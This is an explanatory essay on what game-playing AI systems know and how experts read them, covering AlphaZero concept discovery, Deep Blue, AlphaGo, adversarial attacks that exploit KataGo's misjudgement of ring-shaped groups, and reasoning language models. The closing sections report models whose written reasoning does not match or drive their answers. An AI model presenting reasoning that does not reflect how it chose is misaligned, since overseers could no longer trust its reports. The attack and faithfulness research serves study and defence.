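*How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis (Schut, 2025), describes how the team picked the positions. AlphaZero played 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of openings. The researchers took two versions of the network from late in training, 75 Elo points apart, and kept 3,974 positions where the two preferred different moves and the difference affected the stronger version's evaluation. AlphaZero was already stronger than any human when it learned whatever separates the two versions.

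The researchers ran the search from each position and compared its chosen line with a line that had a lower value or fewer visits. They skipped pairs that were nearly equal on both counts, since the search might have picked between them arbitrarily. For each remaining pair, they solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺<sub>t</sub> ≥ v · z⁻<sub>t</sub> for every t ≤ T

Here z⁺<sub>t</sub> and z⁻<sub>t</sub> are the same layer's activity after t moves of the chosen line and the rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. The direction v gives each position a score, and ‖v‖₁ is the total size of v's weights, ignoring their signs. The problem is to find the smallest weights that score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step. As with the probes for human concepts, this pushes most of the weights to zero.

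As printed, the problem has a useless solution, because setting every weight to zero satisfies all the conditions. The researchers presumably required a minimum gap between the scores, or ruled out zero in some other way. Suppose the gap has to be at least 2, and the layer has only three numbers:

| Position | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen line, after one move | 5 | 2 | 1 |
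| Rejected line, after one move | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Chosen line, after two moves | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Rejected line, after two moves | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The best solution gives the first number a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. The chosen line then leads by 2 after one move and by 3 after two.

Schut and colleagues call this a dynamic concept because it belongs to a sequence of positions. In the thesis, Schut compares it to a car's acceleration, which can't be seen in a single photograph the way the car's being on a motorway can. For plans that prevent something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality, so the score has to stay lower along the chosen line than along the rejected one. They also add rejected lines that branch off later, to narrow down the possible directions.

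Even so, some direction will nearly always satisfy the conditions. A line of 15 half-moves, with one rejected line at each of ten branching points, gives about 150 comparisons, while the layers the team studied have 16,384 numbers. The direction may fit only that one position.

The method worked on concepts that people already know. On a standard collection of strategic puzzles, the directions put unseen pairs of lines in the right order at least 90% of the time. For Stockfish's evaluation terms, which apply to single positions, the figure was 73% to 77%. Adding a strategic direction to the network's activity also helped the policy head solve more puzzles on the same theme, so the network can use at least some of the information in that direction. But this test relied on puzzles that people had sorted by theme, and no such collection exists for a concept nobody has named.

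### Which concepts survived

The researchers used two filters to discard directions that were useless or already familiar.

A concept had to be teachable to a weaker program. The researchers collected prototypes, which are positions from AlphaZero's games that fitted the concept. They then looked for the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this weaker version to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

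Networks trained on prototypes improved much more than networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they agreed with the final network about as often as versions with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. They also did better on random positions, so they must have learned some chess beyond the concept from the prototypes.

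This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to how they chose the weaker network, so earlier versions may have already known many of the rejected concepts rather than been unable to learn them.

The concepts also had to be new to people. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they calculated the rank of the network's activity, the number of independent patterns needed to reproduce it. In layer 19, the last before the network splits into its policy and value heads, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. The boards themselves had ranks of 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters, so AlphaZero's positions were no more varied by this measure.

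Rank counts every independent pattern, however faint or useless, so the 412 extra patterns aren't 412 chess ideas. The researchers used the comparison to decide where to look, and concentrated on layer 19 and a layer in the policy head with a similar difference.

To score each concept, the researchers tried to rebuild its direction from patterns in human games and from the same number of patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave a smaller error for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

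A concept that passes is unusual in games between people, but players may still know the idea. For example, they might understand a queen sacrifice but avoid it because it's too risky in a timed game.

### Four grandmasters

In the 2023 version of the study, Schut and colleagues name the players who took part. Vladimir Kramnik had already worked on the search for human concepts in AlphaZero. Dommaraju Gukesh became world champion in 2024, Hou Yifan is a former women's world champion, and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave is a former world champion in blitz, a fast form of chess. The researchers published the scores without saying whose they were.

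Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never named or described a concept. They report a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, which seems to count the repeated puzzles twice.

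| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The last result is uncertain. The 2025 version gives these counts but reports an improvement of only 6 percentage points, which fits a score of 7 out of 16, the 44% that Schut reports in the thesis. All four players improved under either figure. Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51.

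Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it must be at least about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is encouraging for such a small study but far from conclusive, and the researchers themselves call the result a proof of concept.

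A bigger problem is that the study had no control group for the grandmasters. The weaker networks had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions or took a final test on a concept they hadn't seen. Schut acknowledges in the thesis that the players may have learned something more general than the concepts, such as which patterns an engine would consider. A player who notices in the middle stage that the natural move is usually wrong could do better on the last set of puzzles without learning any of the concepts.

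Schut and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because grandmasters routinely look for surprising moves and work with engines. But the grandmasters solved only a quarter of the puzzles at first, so they could still benefit from a hint that the obvious move may be wrong. The networks also improved on random positions, which is another reason to take general learning seriously.

An answer was scored as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and in the 2023 version Schut and colleagues explain that the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. A different move that was just as good would also have counted as wrong. So the scores roughly measure how well someone can predict AlphaZero after studying its search, which is useful to anyone trying to understand the program, but they don't measure how much better the grandmasters would play. The scores may understate that ability to predict,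 since the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose another.

### A bishop move and its explanations

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept at first, and two of four after seeing AlphaZero's lines. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural move towards the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead. If Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, the bishop goes back to e3, the grandmaster's choice, but Black's pawn has now advanced.

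The search contains a line in which this pawn makes a remarkable difference:

1. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured there.
2. Black's knight jumps to g4, which opens a line from Black's bishop to White's queen.
3. White takes the knight and lets the bishop take the queen.
4. White's bishop recaptures on d4.

White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn hadn't moved, White would be losing.

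A strong player can check that claim by setting up both positions. But even if it's correct, AlphaZero may not have played the bishop move for the sake of the queen sacrifice. In the main line in Schut's thesis, Black exchanges knights before pushing the pawn to h6, White keeps the queen, and the line ends with White slightly better. The sacrifice comes from a side line that the researchers considered critical.

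The grandmaster studied the same search and gave other reasons for the move. With the pawn on h6, Black's plan of pushing a pawn to f5 is less effective, and White has a target for a pawn advance on that side of the board. In both explanations, the bishop move is meant to provoke the pawn move, but the reasons this helps White are different. The search can support both explanations because AlphaZero's score for the bishop move averages over all the lines it examined following that move.

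In the final test, the grandmaster found a bishop move that would force an enemy rook into a passive position before White started play on the other side of the board. In another puzzle, the grandmaster moved Black's bishop to c6 to discourage a pawn advance. Both moves resemble the earlier one because they restrict the opponent first. But someone who had learned only to look for unexpected bishop moves might also have found them.

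### Where the teaching failed

Another concept involves accepting a material disadvantage for more space. In its first-stage puzzle, White is a pawn down and pushes another pawn to g4, gaining ground near Black's king. The grandmaster found this move. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster remarked that White was in no hurry and that Black had no counterplay, but admitted missing a useful queen move to g2.

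In the final test, AlphaZero again passes up a chance to win back material and pushes its a-pawn to a4. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply by moving a rook to c5 and try to hold on to the extra material. AlphaZero's line includes this reply. White keeps pushing the pawn to a5 and then a6 to weaken Black's pawns, and the search treats the rook on c5 as badly placed.

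The grandmaster and the program had therefore considered the same moves and disagreed about the resulting position. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player hadn't learned the concept, and suggest that people give more weight to material and to getting the king to safety. The search tree can't settle such a disagreement by itself, because it shows a low score for Black's position but not what is wrong with the rook. They also suggest that future studies let players try their own moves against AlphaZero. With that option, the grandmaster could have played Black after the rook move and seen what went wrong.

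The result also shows the risk of reading too much into individual puzzles. This player chose AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching and a different move in another puzzle afterwards. If the two puzzles had come in the opposite order, the teaching would have seemed to work.

### Slow wins and practical choices

Some disagreements between the grandmasters and AlphaZero may have come from their different aims, which Schut's thesis describes, rather than from differences in knowledge. AlphaZero's search assumes an opponent as good as AlphaZero, whereas people play against other people, who get tired, run short of time and make mistakes.

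In a drawn position, a person may choose a move that complicates the game, hoping the opponent will make a mistake, even if the move is slightly worse against perfect play. AlphaZero has no reason to do this. In one drawn puzzle from the study, it forces the draw by pushing a pawn to g4, and the grandmaster objected to this choice.

The difference is just as clear in winning positions, where grandmasters often simplify to win quickly and avoid risk, while AlphaZero sometimes chooses a slow strategic win. As in Hex, its training counts a win the same whether it takes 30 moves or 130. Suppose a move that wins quickly has a value of 0.97 and one that wins slowly has a value of 0.98. AlphaZero then has reason to choose the slow win, although most people would give up 0.01 to finish sooner.

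Nothing in AlphaZero's objective favours slow, strategic play, though an onlooker might think AlphaZero prefers it. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) reports that Leela's developers have since added an output that predicts how many half-moves remain in the game. A search can use this prediction to choose the quicker of two equally certain wins.

This makes the grandmasters' scores harder to interpret. Schut mentions puzzles in which the grandmasters chose to simplify, and under the study's scoring, a player who took a safe, quick win lost the point if AlphaZero preferred a slow one. The player may have understood AlphaZero's plan and had a good reason not to follow it. To predict AlphaZero's move in such positions, a player has to know its objective as well as its concepts.

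Schut also thinks AlphaZero relies less on general rules than people do. People learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety, and these rules affect which moves they consider. AlphaZero seems quicker to abandon such rules and to switch from one side of the board to the other. It can also defend complicated positions that a person would avoid for fear of miscalculating. Schut presents these explanations as conjectures, and the study wasn't designed to distinguish between them.

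### Concepts without names

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, as chess students often do from sets of puzzles on one theme. This meant the researchers didn't have to invent explanations that might have been wrong, but it also means that nobody has put the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues say that the concept behind the bishop move seems to use tactical threats and the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, but this description is general enough to fit a lot of good chess. They concede that it isn't clear what the examples have in common, or what makes them a single concept for AlphaZero.

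They also tried to work out what the new concepts are by linking them to known ones that tend to appear in the same positions. The bishop concept is linked to White's space and to recapturing pieces, and the space-for-material concept is linked to active rooks and an unsafe king. These links fit the puzzles, but the full network contains 180,609 of 625,681 possible links, or 29%. With so many links, a few that make sense for a particular puzzle aren't strong evidence about what the concept is.

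Schut compares the new concepts to untranslatable words, such as the Dutch *gezellig*, which English speakers can approximate with "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". A Dutch speaker can also explain a learner's mistakes in using the word, but AlphaZero could give the grandmaster who rejected the pawn push to a4 only more moves and numbers.

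## What experts recovered from the games alone, and what they missed

The grandmasters in Schut's study could look at AlphaZero's search. But most experts who write about game-playing programs have only the moves, which they interpret much as they would a human opponent's. Measurements of the network, programmers' accounts and the program's logs sometimes show whether the experts were right.

Experts have been best at identifying what a program values on the way to winning, because they can look for habits across hundreds of games. They have been worst at explaining why it chose a particular move. Their success at identifying plans falls in between, since a plan is easier to recognise when the program has carried out similar ones before. Experts already knew that the programs' final goal was to win, which saved them from some mistakes, particularly with AlphaGo.

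### Habits across many games

In the 2019 book *Game Changer*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler and women's international master Natasha Regan described AlphaZero's style after studying thousands of its games. AlphaZero often advanced a pawn along the edge of the board to restrict the enemy king. It readily gave up material to keep its own pieces mobile and the opponent's shut in. Sadler and Regan also talked to AlphaZero's developers, so they didn't rely on the games alone.

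The later network measurements support the point about mobility, which became an important predictor of the value head's forecasts during training. They also suggest rewording the point about material, because AlphaZero's piece values were close to the textbook ones and it doesn't seem to value a pawn less than people do. A player who gives up a pawn for an attack may still give the pawn its usual value and think the attack is worth more.

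AlphaZero seems to value particular combinations of pieces differently from Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of AlphaZero's games that suggested this, and they treat the fading of Stockfish's imbalance term in AlphaZero's later layers as support for it.

The probes don't help with the rook's pawns, because they did worst on concepts involving pawns. A better test would be to count how often AlphaZero advances these pawns and compare that with how often Stockfish and grandmasters do so in similar positions. Varying the opponent would also help, since a habit that appears mainly in wins against Stockfish may just be a good way to beat Stockfish.

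### Kramnik's reading of the training games

Vladimir Kramnik's study of AlphaZero in training is a cleaner test because he wrote down his assessment before seeing McGrath and colleagues' measurements. The team had versions of AlphaZero from different points in training play each other, and gave Kramnik a random sample of 100 games from each pairing.

| Training steps of the two versions | Kramnik's assessment |
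|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | The earlier version has a crude idea of material and loses it in complicated exchanges. The later one has a solid grasp of it. |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | The main difference is king safety in unbalanced positions. The earlier version underestimates its opponent's attacks and overestimates its own. |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | The later version knows much better which attacks will succeed. It sometimes accepts sacrificed material, defends and wins. |

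This matches the measurements well. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network did most of its learning about material between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and that king safety became important from about step 32,000.

Someone who had seen no games might also have guessed that material would come before king safety, because people learn them in that order. The timing in Kramnik's assessment is more impressive, because he placed the change from material to king safety at about the right point in training. He left out mobility, which became important over the same period. Poor mobility may be harder to notice in a game than a failed attack, because its effects are spread over many moves.

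Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. Tactics are short, forcing sequences that win material or give mate, while positional play involves advantages that take many moves to matter. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is because, early in training, the network spreads its probabilities almost evenly over the legal moves, so the search has to cover many of them and can't go deep. As the network learns to give bad moves low probabilities, the search can follow longer plans.

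To test the idea, Kramnik picked ten tactical openings and ten positional ones, all of which experts consider equal. McGrath and colleagues then had pairs of AlphaZero versions play 100 games from each opening, or 1,000 for each set.

| Versions | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 to 64,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
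| 32,000 to 64,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The gains were slightly larger in the tactical openings, but McGrath and colleagues call the difference marginal. Even if all the games were independent, the first difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors from zero and the second about 2.6. The real uncertainty is greater because each set has only ten openings.

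Draws make the result even harder to interpret. Quiet, positional openings produce more of them, which limits the later version's lead, however well it plays. Without the draws, the order reverses, with the 128,000-step version winning 91% of decisive games from positional openings and 81% from tactical ones.

If AlphaZero learned tactics first, its positional play should also catch up later, but the gap between the two gains grew from 22 points to 29. Kramnik could still be right, since AlphaZero may have learned its tactics before 32,000 steps or its positional play after 128,000. These games provide little evidence either way.

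### The Deep Blue move

An expert can infer much less from a single move. In the first game of the 1997 rematch between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue, Kasparov was already winning when Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 on move 44, which only hastened its defeat. Kasparov and his team looked for a reason and decided that the computer must have searched far enough ahead to see that the natural alternative also lost. In a radio essay for the University of Houston, Andy Boyd recounts the statistician Nate Silver's later argument that the move badly shook Kasparov, who took it for a sign of "superior intelligence".

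Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, attributes the move to a bug, though reports differ on what the bug did. According to Klint Finley, who covered Silver's book for *Wired*, Campbell said that the program couldn't select a move and picked one at random. In a broadcast on UALR Public Radio (2014), Campbell recalled that Deep Blue was calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then switched to a completely different move "at the last second". Both accounts could be true if the bug triggered a fallback that ignored the calculation, and in either case there was no deep plan behind the move.

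Some reports link the bug to the wrong move. Finley quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising Deep Blue for "defending while ahead", but Deep Blue was losing the game in which the bug occurred. TIME links the bug to the move that convinced Kasparov that IBM had cheated. That move came in the second game, which Deep Blue won, and The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that IBM had fixed the bug by then. So the bug can explain the strange rook move but not the subtle play a day later. How much the first game affected Kasparov in the second is speculation.

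Kasparov knew Deep Blue's objective but still misread the move because he was wrong about how the program chose it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, he had the right reward function (R) but the wrong planner (p). An expert who assumes that a strong program has a good reason for every move will find a reason even for a move caused by a fault.

The computer's logs could have settled the question. Kasparov asked for them, but IBM released them only after taking Deep Blue apart. According to The Conversation, later analysis of the logs showed that Deep Blue had made several big mistakes.

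### AlphaGo's loose endgames and move 37

Observers of AlphaGo first misjudged its objective. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. When ahead near the end of a game, it often gave away a point or two with moves that professionals would normally count as errors. A human player who is ahead usually tries to keep as large a lead as possible, partly as insurance.

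DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so giving up two points was a good idea if it removed a small risk of losing. If every reasonable move wins, their chances of winning may also differ by less than the error in AlphaGo's estimates, which makes the choice almost arbitrary.

Once observers took this objective into account, the loose moves looked more like a sign that AlphaGo was comfortably ahead. A program that plays endgames badly should also lose points in close games, whereas one that plays only to win should become precise when a point matters and take risks when it is behind. Because AlphaGo played only to win, the final margin is a poor guide to how close its games were. In 2017, it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

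An observer who knows the objective still needs to know the correct result to tell which loose moves are harmless. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, use an exact solver to find perfect play in endgame puzzles, then compare it with the moves KataGo chooses with and without search. With a solver, a researcher can tell whether a move loses only a point or the whole game.

The most famous move of the match with Lee was move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players usually thought this kind of move gave the opponent too much territory along the side. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. After AlphaGo won, people began to call it creative.

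David Silver, who led the project, reported that AlphaGo's policy network had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. The network had learned from human games, so its estimate matched the commentators' expectations. AlphaGo chose the move because its search and value estimates outweighed that low probability.

Without a search, the network would have been very unlikely to play move 37, and a short search can also skip a move with such a low prior.

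The low prior confirms that the move was unusual, which is what people meant by calling it creative, but doesn't explain why the move was good. That explanation would have to come from the lines AlphaGo searched and its evaluations of their final positions.

### KataGo's blind spot

In the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, it made a mistake on move 79 while its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said the estimate dropped sharply only around move 87. Researchers later found a way to produce much worse misjudgements on demand in KataGo, the strongest open Go program.

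Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had access to the network's outputs for any position, but not its weights.

The first adversary got KataGo's network to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing was safe and trained another adversary, which found a weakness in how KataGo judges groups of stones.

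In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group. The opponent captures the group by filling all the empty points next to it, known as its liberties. A group that encloses two separate empty areas, called eyes, is normally safe. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

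The adversary beats KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, but loses to human amateurs. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents therefore did not indicate how it would do against the adversary.

#### What people knew, and what they learned from the adversary

In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, recalls that people first noticed the trouble with ring-shaped groups in about 2020 or 2021. At the time, Wu tested several other programs modelled on AlphaZero, and all of them misjudged the same positions. But these positions are rare in normal games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness to beat KataGo. Experts seem to have missed that a weak player could steer nearly every game into such a position.

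Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then played it without help from a computer. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. With that advantage, a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and the similar program Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move.

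An expert can recognise a pattern only if it appears in the games. This pattern hardly ever appeared in self-play or in matches between strong players, but the adversary produced it many times.

In luigi's forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests an explanation for the mistake. A network may learn something like a rule that follows a group in every direction, adding up its liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A ring has no end, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly. Suppose a ring has eight liberties and the group surrounding it has 12. The ring will lose a race to capture, but a network that counts the ring's liberties twice would get 16 and predict that it wins. Wu estimates that the simple rule works on more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one.

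RobertJasiek objected that this was guesswork about a black box, since nobody had found such a rule inside the network. Wu agreed that it was "definitely" unproven but had more evidence than the moves alone. KataGo has an extra output that predicts who will end up owning each point on the board, and Wu had watched how it changed after small edits to a position. The big errors appeared when an added connection closed a group into a ring, but not when the group surrounded another without closing the ring.

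Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that differed only in whether one stone completed the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. These results are consistent with a specific fault in judging rings, but they don't establish what the network computes.

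#### Search and other defences

Searching more makes KataGo harder to beat but doesn't remove the weakness. The table shows how often the best attackers won at different amounts of search. "Visits" are the positions KataGo searches before each move, and about 64 are enough to make it superhuman.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 (no search) | 100% |
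| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

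The rates at one million and ten million visits come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. The network misjudges the ring in position after position until the search gets close enough to the capture, so averaging doesn't cancel this error as it would cancel random ones.

The later rows show attempts at defence. From December 2022, Wu had KataGo play a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with ring-shaped groups. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version, even with KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

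Wu had expected this kind of partial success. The network first learned to judge positions a few moves before the capture, and it learned to judge the positions leading up to those only after further rounds of training. An attacker could still win by making the capture inevitable much earlier.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked newer versions and tried two more defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same research, gives the 27% figure for December 2023. The May 2024 version had trained on more ring positions but lost more often at the same number of visits. It faced a different attacker, so the extra losses don't show that it was weaker. Each win rate depends on how well the researchers trained the attacker, so it is a minimum for what a better attacker could achieve.

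One of these defences repeated the cycle of attack and defence nine times. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the previous attacker, usually more than 95% of the time, but the final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. It had used about a quarter as much computing as its opponent. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did help against some attacks.

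The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Wu suspected the convolutional design was to blame, because it passes information between neighbouring points and so favours local rules. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play. With enough search, it reached the level of top human players, but it lost 78% of its games to a modified version of the original adversary. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since a program that only meets opponents like itself may never have to learn about rings.

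They also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but was less effective with more search. The mistake is surprising because the network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids.

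It can be hard to tell from the games which weakness an attack uses. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, one reader thought several of the newer attacks looked like a version of the horizon effect. Wu replied that two of them, including the one on the transformer, were still attacks on ring-shaped groups.

These results cover versions up to May 2024, and KataGo has kept training since. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. People need far fewer examples. The rings in these attacks differ in size, location and the stones inside them. A human who understands the idea can defend against all of them about equally well, but the KataGo versions that had learned to stop one kind of ring kept losing to the next.

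## Language models that write out their search

The experts who studied AlphaGo and KataGo had to describe in their own words what the programs were doing. A reasoning language model is a network that its developers have trained to write out its working, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. It produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The working often looks like a search, in which the model tries one approach, runs into a problem and goes back to try another.

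A language model that writes out its search resembles AlphaZero in some ways. In both, a network trained in advance proposes each step, and spending more computation on a choice tends to improve the result. The training can also be similar. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, rewarded correct answers and proper formatting but ignored the content of the reasoning.

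AlphaZero's search is ordinary code, separate from its network. In a reasoning model, the network itself carries out the steps, writes the only readable record of them, and produces the answer. No game rules determine which steps are allowed. The model may dismiss an option without writing it down, and its answer may not depend on what it wrote.

### A search tree in text

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of search with one language model. They trained it entirely on text records of chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Given a chess position, it could list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning with each, which it had learned to do from Stockfish's evaluations. It could also write out the position after a move, and did so correctly 99.6% of the time even on randomly generated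 boards that would never occur in a game.

In external search, a tree search like AlphaZero's calls the model at every position. The estimated chess rating rose from 2,923 without search to 2,988 with 100 rounds of search and 3,209 with 2,000. These ratings are rough because the scale comes from fast games, which the search was too slow to play. The model can also replace the rules of chess, as MuZero's network does, but its predicted positions are written as text, so anyone can check them on a board.

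In internal search, the model writes the tree itself. Schultz and colleagues built small minimax trees with Stockfish's scores, converted them to text and trained the model to write similar ones. In one position, the model first scores a move to d6 highest. It then writes out its three best moves one step further and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model played better when it wrote larger trees.

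The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. A reader can repeat the minimax calculation and check whether the chosen move has the best score. Even if it does, the written scores may not have determined the choice, because the network could have selected the move in some other way and produced a tree to match. A good test would be to change one score in the tree and let the model continue from there.

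### Chess reasoning in ordinary language

Schultz and colleagues' model couldn't explain anything in English, since it had seen only game data. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes later experiments with a general language model of 7 billion parameters. The researchers taught one version to name the best move immediately and another to write a line of four to six half-moves followed by an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to improve both versions' reasoning in words. Both played about equally well afterward, but the first version's moves often had little connection with its reasoning, while the second's mostly agreed with it. Another language model judged whether the moves and reasoning agreed, but agreement doesn't show that the reasoning caused the moves.

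The researchers also turned alpha-beta searches into sentences, but training a model on them made it play worse. Much of the text was stock phrasing. After brief training, a small test model could predict 71% of the tokens with more than 99.5% confidence, so text can look like a thorough search while containing little information about chess.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) scores the quality of a model's reasoning separately from the quality of its move. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) uses a chess model that reasons in its internal activity instead of in words. Reinforcement learning reduced the model's illegal moves and stopped it from inventing checkmates, but its accuracy levelled off, as did the accuracy of an earlier model that reasoned in words.

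In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions*, Parfenova (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its chess moves identify those moves. GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in endgame puzzles. Parfenova then removed the move names from the explanations and had two other models guess which move each explanation was about.

| What the guessing model received | Llama-3.3-70B guessed the move | Qwen3-32B guessed the move |
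|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and explanation without move names | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Most of the useful information was therefore the name of the move, but the text could still influence a choice. When Parfenova gave another model a brief explanation from the wrong puzzle, it ranked the right move among its top three in 26% of puzzles, down from 42%. These comparisons used only 50 puzzles and models that play chess badly. GPT-4.1-mini found the solution in about 8% of its attempts, and a weak model might not recognise a move even from a good explanation.

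### Working that a program can check

Reasoning in ordinary sentences is hard to check, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to solve mazes by writing out the steps of A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Each step gives a square and its costs, so a program can replay the search and find any illegal step.

| Length of a correct search, in tokens | Mazes solved | Solutions with entirely valid working |
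|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500, as in training | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The last row is less damning than it looks, because a single mistake invalidates the whole working. A search of 4,250 tokens has about 850 steps, so one mistake in every 1,300 steps would invalidate nearly half of the searches.

In a second experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues found that training a model to write out a search helped greatly even when the searches it learned from were for the wrong mazes. They paired each training maze with the search from a different maze. The resulting model solved 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on the right searches and 10.0% for one trained to give only the solution. Reinforcement learning didn't reliably make the written searches more valid. On one type of maze, it raised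 the share solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those solutions with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

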